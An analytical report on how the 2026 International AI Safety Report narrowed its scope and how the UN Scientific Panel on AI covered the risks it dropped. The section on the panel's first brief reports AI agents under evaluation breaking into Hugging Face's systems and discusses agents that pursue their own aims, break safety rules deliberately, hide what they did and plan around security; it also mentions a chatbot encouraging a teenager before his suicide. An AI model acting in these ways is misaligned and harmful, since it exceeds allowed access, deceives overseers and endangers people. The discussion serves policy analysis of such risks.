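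Bengio writes in the foreword that he narrowed the scope "following extensive consultation". He did so because he thought rigorous analysis would be especially valuable where uncertainty is high and he wanted the report to complement other efforts, including the UN Scientific Panel.

In its introduction, the International AI Safety Report calls the problem this uncertainty creates for governments the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence of its effects arrives slowly. Governments may choose the wrong measures if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait. The report concentrates on the areas scientists understand least because the dilemma is worst there.

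This works well for loss of control, where most of the evidence comes from laboratories and theory, but less well for some of the other choices. The International AI Safety Report says there is now robust evidence of harms from AI-generated media, yet it kept its section on them. It dropped the section on environmental effects, although the size of those effects depends heavily on the newest models and data centres.

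A test based on capability explains the list better than one based on uncertainty. Fake images and attempts at manipulation become more convincing as models improve. Whether a developer may copy a novel without paying doesn't depend much on how capable the resulting model is. Bias is harder to place, because a more capable model can be more or less biased than the one before it.

The report's history also gives some support to the change, since the second edition is closer to the original 2023 remit, which covered only frontier AI. But the founding rules, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), say that the reports should aim to be "comprehensive of capabilities and risks" for whichever AI systems are in scope. Chatbots are in scope and bias is one of their risks, so supporters of the first edition can cite a founding document too.

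### Who commissions the report and who controls it

Britain commissioned the report, and the Crown owns the copyright. The AI Security Institute provides the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal research institute where Bengio is scientific adviser. In January 2025 Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* confirmed that the British government would keep providing the secretariat and that Bengio would remain chair for that year. Neither Bengio's forewords nor the press release gives the report's cost.

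The founding rules gave Bengio the final decision on the scope, writers and wording. Governments nominate the members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts. If they can't agree, Bengio decides, and a member who still objects may have the objection noted in the text. The British government wrote these rules for the first report and meant to review them before any later one. In July 2025 its notice about Bengio's panel still described the same process.

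Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers in 2026, said on a podcast by the think tank CSIS that the secretariat was "just responsible for delivery" and that Mila, not the government, held the writers' contracts (transcript in StationLM, *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report*, 2026). His colleague Stephen Casper said the writers did not have to accept comments from governments or companies. He recalled that one very prominent AI organisation disliked a paragraph and failed to get it changed.

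Clare's description slightly understates the secretariat's role. Under the founding rules, its staff also advise Bengio on whom to recruit and how to make the text suit policymakers, and they coordinate the edits after the panel has commented. They can influence the report through this work without giving orders.

Bengio and colleagues say that the writers had "full discretion" over the content. That strongly protects findings from a minister who wants them softened. It matters less for scope, because a writer with complete freedom to describe cyberattacks still can't add a chapter on copyright. If the 2024 rules still applied, Bengio decided the scope.

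### Politics or a division of labour?

The report may have narrowed because of the politics of 2025, or because its organisers left some subjects to the UN. The dates are compatible with both explanations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | The Carnegie Endowment proposes two coordinated reports, one independent and one from the UN |
| January 2025 | The first full edition comes out |
| February 2025 | Planning for the second edition starts; the Paris summit takes place and Britain renames its institute |
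| May 2025 | The British institute publishes its new research agenda |
| July 2025 | Planning ends |
| August 2025 | The UN General Assembly creates the scientific panel |
| February 2026 | The second edition comes out; the General Assembly appoints the panel's members |

The idea of dividing the work predates the 2025 turn. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment proposed that the two reports complement each other, with the UN drawing on the independent report's technical depth. It warned that tying them too closely could slow the independent report. Governments had also committed to a UN panel before the Paris summit, so Bengio could have planned around the panel in the spring of 2025, months before it formally existed.

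The people in charge of planning also suggest continuity. Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the first edition, and Sören Mindermann, its scientific lead, both advised Bengio in that phase, so the narrower report was not the work of a new team.

The division of labour is a weaker explanation for which subjects stayed. The report kept its section on jobs, even though the ILO and the OECD were already running a network of observatories on the subject and the UN panel was expected to look at AI's economic effects. It dropped the section on the environment, which also had its own observatory by then.

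The main evidence for the political explanation is that the 2026 risk chapter resembles the British institute's research agenda of May 2025. Every section of the chapter fits under one of the agenda's six areas, and none of the six subjects dropped from the report is a heading in the agenda. The institute's staff run the report's secretariat, and the agenda came out while the second edition was still being planned.

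This is suggestive, but a shared interest in frontier AI would produce much the same list of risks. The two groups read the same research and talk to many of the same people. The institute had also been testing for several of these risks since 2023, and the report's first edition had sections on them before the institute changed its name.

American pressure is harder to see in the report. The White House had asked NIST to remove diversity and climate change from its risk framework, and the report did drop bias and the environment. But it kept sections on loss of control, which Lutnick had left off his list of tasks, and on jobs, although Vance had dismissed fears about them. A report written to please Washington would probably have dropped those sections too.

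Bengio still seems interested in what he cut. The new edition dropped its section on market concentration, but in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview published on the day of the launch, he worried that companies might use AI to create or preserve monopolies and that politicians might use it to hold on to power. He thought these problems got less attention than they deserved.

The language of the ministers who introduced the report did change. In 2025 Peter Kyle and his French counterpart, Clara Chappaz, wrote in their foreword that "there will be no adoption of this technology without safety". A year later Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote of trust, adoption, and AI that "delivers security, opportunity and growth", and used the word "safety" only in names and titles. The report kept "safety" in its title after the institute behind it had dropped the word from its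 own name.

The public record does not show which explanation is right. Bengio has not said whom he consulted, what they asked for or when he made the decision. As late as July 2025, the official notice said only that the second publication would "build on the content of the first" and did not mention a narrower scope. A list of the people consulted, or a summary of their answers, would probably be enough to decide between the two explanations. On the available evidence, a planned division of labour is the better explanation, mainly because the idea came first and Bengio had the authority to carry it out. Some of the governments he consulted may still have been glad that particular subjects were dropped.

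### Two updates in between

The team published two shorter reports in late 2025 because a yearly edition could not keep up with the technology. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered new capabilities and their implications for biological weapons, cyberattacks, jobs and the oversight of AI systems. The second, published in November, covered safeguards and risk management.

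None of the six dropped subjects was a main topic of either update, so governments relying on the series have had no full treatment of bias or the environment since the first edition. This doesn't prove that the scope had already narrowed, because the team had chosen areas where a lot had changed since January.

### The missing American name

Saif Khan, a Commerce Department official, represented the United States on the advisory panel for the first edition. On 4 July 2025, nearly six months into Trump's term, the list of Bengio's advisers still included an American, Abby Warren, a Commerce Department lawyer working on AI and technology. Both updates that autumn described a panel from 30 countries.

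The February 2026 edition lists 29 countries on its panel. The United States is the only member of the first edition's panel no longer listed, while China and India remain.

Bengio confirmed at the launch that the Americans had declined to sign the final report, though he said they had commented on earlier versions. He added that wider international agreement would have been better. The Commerce Department did not answer a request for comment, so the administration's reasons are unknown.

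The United States may have objected to something in the text, but the founding process let panel members record their disagreements, so an American official could have stayed on the list and attached a dissent. A general retreat from international bodies seems at least as likely an explanation, since the United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement the month before. Kratsios rejected global governance in New Delhi, which fits that explanation. But opposition to global governance is a poor reason to avoid this report, which is not binding and makes no policy recommendations.

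The American position on the International AI Safety Report looks odder beside the New Delhi declaration. The administration declined to back the report, which consists almost entirely of evidence about AI's risks, but in the same month it endorsed the declaration, which calls for almost no such evidence.

The report lost the formal support of the US government, which has most of the leading developers within its borders and tests their models in secret. If narrowing the scope was partly an attempt to keep that support, it failed. But researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton still helped to write the report, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI still reviewed drafts, so in practice it lost less than the headlines suggested.

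### Is the narrower report better?

Clare said on the podcast that the report's scope was huge in one sense but "actually quite narrow" in another, because it covers only the emerging risks of general-purpose AI. His host gave police facial recognition as an example of what it leaves out.

The shorter edition is easier for a minister with little time to use. Its three main chapters fill 130 pages, compared with 185 in 2025, and most of the cuts are in the risk chapter. It also gives less space to subjects where other bodies have better data, such as electricity use, which the IEA already tracks.

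Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official and a senior adviser to both editions, praised the report for covering more than catastrophes. At a session in New Delhi, she said she was glad that it was still "anchored in that broader aperture of risk", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). She argued that the real danger to democracy comes from many harms arriving together, such as manipulation, lost jobs and people giving up control over their own decisions. She considered a wrong diagnosis by a medical AI system in some ways as important as a biological threat.

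Her argument is a good one for keeping jobs and autonomy in the report, but it also counts against the cuts. If harms compound, reviewers need to see them together. For example, a worker may lose her job to AI and then have a biased hiring tool reject her application for another. The second edition covers the job loss but leaves the hiring bias to the UN.

At the same session, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, wanted governments in South-East Asia to begin with dangers that people already face, such as sexual images made with AI, because otherwise the discussion might "feel too theoretical" and her colleagues would lose interest. The report still covers such images, but its stated preference for uncertain risks at the frontier goes against her advice. A section on the research divide may have been among the more relevant ones for a country where few people yet use AI.

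Nobody at the session mentioned that the cuts also make it harder to track problems over time. A series of reports is most useful when it covers the same subjects each time, so that readers can see whether a problem is growing. The first edition set a baseline for bias, privacy and the environment. Without a second measurement by the same team, governments can't easily tell whether conditions in those areas improved in 2025.

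### Plans for a third edition

There will probably be a third edition, though its sponsors have said little about it. In New Delhi, Bengio promised to keep supporting "such reporting". On the CSIS podcast, one of the report's writers hoped "the 2027 report" would have better information on cyberattacks. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a web page that the government has since withdrawn, directs readers to the report's own site for future editions. None of the three gave a publication date or indicated whether the dropped subjects would return.

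Bengio would also like scientists to set out governments' options and the likely consequences of each, while leaving the decision to politicians. If he adds this to the report, the choice of subjects will matter more, because the report will offer no options for dealing with a risk that has no section.

He now has a say in both assessments. He co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel, whose preliminary report of July 2026 includes the environment and human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). His dual role should make it easier to ensure that at least one assessment covers each subject, but it also makes the two less independent of each other than they look.

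### Labels for the second edition

Every risk in the table except human autonomy had its own section in 2025. Bias and privacy count as handed over because Bengio and colleagues mention fairness and privacy among the broader concerns that the UN panel and others consider. They only acknowledge that they left out the environment and copyright.

| Risk | Label in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Studied | Own section, same length as in 2025 |
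| Biological and chemical weapons | Studied | Own section, slightly shorter |
| Fake content and crime | Studied | Own section, with crime now in its title |
| Manipulation | Studied | Own section, longer than in 2025 |
| Accidental harm from unreliable systems | Studied | Own section, slightly longer |
| Loss of control | Studied | Own section, slightly shorter |
| Effects on jobs | Studied | Own section, cut from nine pages to five |
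| Human autonomy | Studied | New section |
| Bias | Handed to another body | The UN panel; also in the footnote on scope |
| Privacy | Handed to another body | The UN panel; also in the footnote on scope |
| Environmental harm | Excluded in writing | The footnote on scope |
| Copyright | Excluded in writing | The footnote on scope |
| Market concentration | Not mentioned | No section and not in the footnote, though a minister's foreword refers to concentrated power |
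| Global divide in AI research | Not mentioned | No section and not in the footnote, though there are figures on uneven use |

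## The United Nations panel and the risks left out elsewhere

### A wide remit without a list

When Bengio narrowed the International AI Safety Report in February 2026, he left some of the wider concerns to the UN Scientific Panel. The panel had no members until the General Assembly appointed them nine days after his report came out.

The UN General Assembly set the panel's remit in August 2025 in Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. In it, governments asked 40 experts to review existing research on AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts" and to publish one summary report a year, with shorter thematic briefs when they think them necessary. The reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. For example, the panel can tell a health ministry how often chatbots get drug doses wrong, but should not tell it to ban the chatbots.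 The panel may cover only non-military AI.

Within that limit, the remit is very wide. It covers benefits as well as harms and is not confined to frontier AI, but it names no risk that the panel must study. The governments did list subjects, including human rights and AI's social, cultural and linguistic effects, but that list was for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly meeting at which the panel presents its report. Bengio could leave bias to the panel, but the panel did not have to study it.

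Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no country can have more than two. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

### The vote on the members

The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The United States could have demanded one, as it did the same morning on a text about the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

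The United States demanded a vote when the panel's members came up for appointment on 12 February 2026. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

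The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Her objection has some force against the dialogue, where governments discuss how to govern AI, but is weak against the panel, which cannot regulate. The panel's first report also has a section on human rights, one of the three missions she named.

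Supporters mostly appealed to fairness. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would let all countries "engage on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity, Newsday reported. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, wanted those countries to have a fair say in how the world governs AI. Few of them have an institute that can test a frontier model, so a free, shared review is more useful to them than to Britain or the United States.

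Britain's representative asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian nominee, who it said had close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

### A short first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The members wrote it in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

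The main text of the panel's report has 36 pages, and some of them describe benefits, such as an AI system that has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The six subjects that lost their sections in Bengio's report had filled 38 pages of the 2025 edition. Page layouts differ, but nobody could expect a report of this length to cover all six in the same depth. It is more useful to ask which of them the panel chose to cover.

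### Bias and privacy

Bias and privacy are the clearest test of the handover, because Bengio had pointed to the UN panel for both.

Bias had eight pages in 2025, but the panel gives it only a few sentences, most of them general. It warns that biased AI can lead to discrimination, which is illegal in most countries, and that the harm often falls on women, children and racial minorities. It cites studies of hiring, lending and health care but does not describe their results. The most striking evidence appears only in a note in the reference list, which records at least 14 known wrongful arrests in the United States after police relied on facial recognition. Nearly all of the people arrested were Black. The note supports a sentence about transparency and access to justice.

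The panel does much better on unequal treatment between languages. Developers train and optimise their models for only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. One of the poorly served languages is Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation to or from Tigrinya has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". This evidence is specific enough for a hospital to act on, unlike anything in the passages on discrimination.

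In 2025, privacy risks took up five pages and technical methods of protection another six. The panel's report has about half a dozen sentences on privacy, one of them repeated almost word for word, and says very little about methods of protection. The panel warns that governments and businesses can use AI to monitor whole populations, that developers' need for data threatens the right to privacy, and that companion chatbots collect very personal information. It cites UN human rights reports, legal scholarship and research on how computer vision supports surveillance.

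The panel acknowledges the problem on both subjects but does not assess it. A ministry that wants to know how common biased decisions are, or which safeguards work, will still learn more from the 2025 edition of the other report.

### The environment and copyright

The longest section of the 2025 risk chapter, at eleven pages, covered the environment. The panel named the environment in the title of one of its seven domains but wrote only one bullet point about it there and another in its list of evidence gaps.

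In the first bullet point, the panel lists energy and water use, greenhouse gas emissions, pressure on critical minerals, and electronic waste. It also warns that the damage falls disproportionately on poorer countries and that people may respond to more efficient AI by using more of it. The bullet point gives no figure for any of these. In the second, the panel explains that nobody yet measures and reports the effects in a standard way across AI's whole life cycle. That fairly describes the evidence on mining and waste, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out electricity, because the International Energy Agency already publishes data on it and the panel cites one of the agency's reports in the same bullet point.

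The same domain has a case study of more than a page on cyberattacks, a subject the British and American bodies already test. It describes how a model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also reports that the best models now succeed on 83.1% of the tasks in CyberGym, which tests whether they can reproduce known software flaws, up from 22.6% a year earlier. These results are important, but the space would have been better used on the environment.

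The panel does mention copyright twice in passing, but this does not replace the five pages of 2025. It first lists clear law on copyrighted training data, along with a reliable energy supply, among the things that attract private investment in computing. Later it includes copyright in a list of legal frameworks that may have to adapt to AI. Neither passage addresses whether writers and artists lose out when developers train models on their work, although the reference list includes a UN news story on the falling incomes of artists.

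### Market concentration and the research divide

The panel covers market concentration and the research divide better than any of the other four subjects.

It spends about a page and a half on concentration, with shorter passages elsewhere, and gives figures:

| Measure, 2025 | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |
| Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |

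Private companies produced 91% of the notable models. Some steps in the supply chain are even more concentrated. Three companies each have at least 80% of the world market for their step: ASML in the machines that print advanced chips, TSMC in making the chips and NVIDIA in designing them.

The panel also considers the consequences of this concentration. Dominant firms can charge high prices. If income moves from workers to the owners of AI, countries that depend on taxing wages could lose revenue. Private firms also make most of the decisions about safeguards and about when to release a model. The panel fears that such concentrated power could help authoritarian governments. Its discussion is shorter than the five pages on market concentration in the 2025 edition, but it does assess these risks.

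On the research divide, the panel argues that access to AI is not enough, because a country that cannot build, inspect or adapt a model has little control over how it works. The four-page section in 2025 covered a similar subject. The panel cites UN trade and development figures showing that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

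The panel also warns that most of the evidence comes from rich, English-speaking countries. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment has fallen by about 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect. If two rich countries can differ this much, neither is a good guide to what will happen in Kenya or Peru.

The panel probably emphasizes the divide because its 40 experts come from every region and because the Group of 77 had been pressing for attention to the issue since before the panel existed. No comparable group of governments has pressed on behalf of copyright holders or victims of biased decisions.

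### The Geneva dialogue

The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) refers to all 193 UN member states.

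The panel had promised to take account of the outcome of the Geneva discussions and to accept new tasks from governments. CADE reports that participants there kept returning to AI divides, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children, and international cooperation. If the panel followed these themes, it would do more work on the research divide and could cover bias and privacy under human rights. The themes do not include the environment or copyright.

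The panel's coverage of children was already one of its strengths, while neither edition of the International AI Safety Report gave them a section of their own. The panel cites an estimate by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, that people have manipulated images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries to make sexual deepfakes. It also describes a 14-year-old boy who killed himself shortly after his chatbot companion encouraged him to "come home". These cases involve both crime and ordinary use, so dividing risks into security and safety would separate harms that the panel can study together.

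### The first brief

The panel's July list of possible subjects for its thematic briefs began with the environment and child safety. The first brief, published on 21 September, was about loss of control.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises findings that the panel wrote up because of an incident that summer. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio said that three conditions had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

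The panel offers two interpretations. The simpler one is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, and safeguards were not improving as fast as the models. The more worrying one is that the way developers now train agents may produce systems that pursue their own aims, break safety rules on purpose and hide what they have done. These problems need different remedies, because a company can fix a badly secured test environment, but better security may not contain an agent that understands it and plans around it.

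The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control. Like the American agencies, it draws on cybersecurity practice, but it also looks to aviation and medicine, which learned from reported accidents and independent scrutiny. Although its remit is far wider than security, the panel now uses some of the same security language, suggesting that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security".

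The brief shows that the panel can respond to an event within months, which a yearly report cannot do. The subject was a reasonable choice because the incident was new and serious. But Bengio's 2026 edition already had eight pages on loss of control, while the environment still had two bullet points and a plan.

### One scientist, two assessments

The panel's members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs on 3 March 2026. Bengio helps to lead both the report that dropped the six subjects and the body that was supposed to consider some of them. The two assessments were also formally linked because, as Bengio and colleagues note, the UN nominated a representative to the advisory panel for the report's 2026 edition.

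The two assessments partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The panel covers market concentration and the research divide, and it writes little about biological weapons beyond saying that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. But it also spends many pages on deception, cyberattack, persuasion and loss of control, which Bengio's other report covers in more depth. Both reports now have little on bias, privacy, the environment or copyright.

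This does not mean that Bengio misled anyone. When he explained the narrower scope, he was not yet co-chair and could not know what 40 people would write, and he is still only one of them. At the launch he emphasised deceptive AI and catastrophic harm, while Ressa warned that the world would miss the technology's benefits if it stayed on its present course, Xinhua reported. Still, he cut his own coverage before the replacement existed. If the division of labour was deliberate, only his side has followed it so far.

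Agreement between the two assessments also carries less weight because they share leadership, and because the panel repeatedly cites the International AI Safety Report and adopts its argument about the "evidence dilemma". A minister who reads the same warning in both should not count it as two independent findings.

### What the panel cannot check

The panel reviews research and does not test models, so it depends on what companies, universities and national institutes choose to study and publish. For example, two of the panel's chapters cite the British institute's experiments on political persuasion. But the institute has published no new bias tests since it was renamed, so it has given the panel nothing recent to cite on that subject. A national decision about what to test can therefore narrow an international review, even though the review's remit has not changed.

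A related problem is that the panel depends on developers for evidence. Much of the case study on cyberattacks comes from Anthropic, which made the model, and Mozilla, which used it to find flaws in its browser. The panel acknowledges that companies design most of the safety tests of their own products and that government experts mainly see the data developers choose to share. The American government could help fill this gap with results from its own reviews, but it keeps those secret and voted against the panel. The panel's two American members bring expertise but not the government's data.

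The report shows signs of haste. The panel compares today's jobs with those of 1945 in the executive summary, but with those of 1940 later in the report. More seriously, the panel reports in the health section that an AI assistant reached 93% diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for a foreign rival, but does not name the assistant or its country. The reference is a trade-press article about an assistant from Sber, Russia's largest bank, which the state controls. The comparison may be sound, but readers should know whose product it favours.

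The panel's funding also raises questions about its independence. The panel relies partly on voluntary contributions, and it thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund in its report. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. The resolution asks that contributions be public and requires members to disclose their interests, but it does not require those disclosures to be public.

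Supporters can reply that this is a first attempt. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for the developing countries' bloc, argues that such a body needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility. The vote gave the panel a good deal of legitimacy, but it has had less time to earn credibility. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its next annual report, due for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, as its first comprehensive one. Governments may then reconsider the panel's future at a UN review of digital cooperation, although its members' terms run until February 2029.

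### Military AI

The Paris statement applied only to civil uses of AI, and the UN panel has a similar limit, which negotiators made stricter over successive drafts. An early draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentioned the non-military domain only when describing an earlier agreement. The draft of 24 June 2025 applied the limit to the resolution. By 17 July, another draft had extended it to everything the panel and the dialogue do.

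In its report, the panel takes this to exclude chemical and biological risks as well, insofar as they concern the military. The panel can assess whether a chatbot would help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not whether it would help an army's laboratory do so, even though the model and the biology could be the same. Cyberattacks raise the same problem, because a model that finds an old flaw in an operating system is as useful to a military hacker as to a criminal.

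The UN discusses military AI elsewhere. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted the resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), which came through its disarmament committee. But the resolution on the panel does not assign the subject to that committee or to any other body. Governments may have needed to exclude military AI from the panel's work to reach agreement, since few want outsiders studying their weapons.

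National bodies have moved toward studying military AI. The British institute works with the defence ministry's science laboratory, and the American centre tests models with the Defense Department and the intelligence services. They publish little of what they learn about weapons. A few governments can therefore study military AI in private. Guterres said the UN panel would put countries without such laboratories on an equal footing, but they cannot turn to it for a shared assessment of military AI.

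### Labels for the UN panel

The labels below are based on what the panel had published by late September 2026, because judging by its remit alone would label every risk except military uses "studied".

| Risk | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Market concentration | Studied | Its own section, with figures |
| Global divide in AI research | Studied | Two sections, and more on languages |
| Bias | Studied | A few general sentences, with the best evidence in the references |
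| Privacy | Studied | About half a dozen sentences, mainly on surveillance |
| Environmental harm | Studied | Two bullet points without figures; a brief planned |
| Copyright | Not mentioned | The word appears twice, but not the harm to creators |
| Loss of control | Studied | In the report, and the subject of the first brief |
| Cyberattack | Studied | A long case study |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Studied | Mostly as an evidence gap, and only for non-military use |
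| Persuasion and misinformation | Studied | Two sections |
| Accidental harm | Studied | False answers, and errors in medical translation |
| Effects on jobs | Studied | Its own section on the economy |
| Harm to children | Studied | Two sections; a brief planned |
| Military uses | Excluded in writing | Resolution 79/325 |
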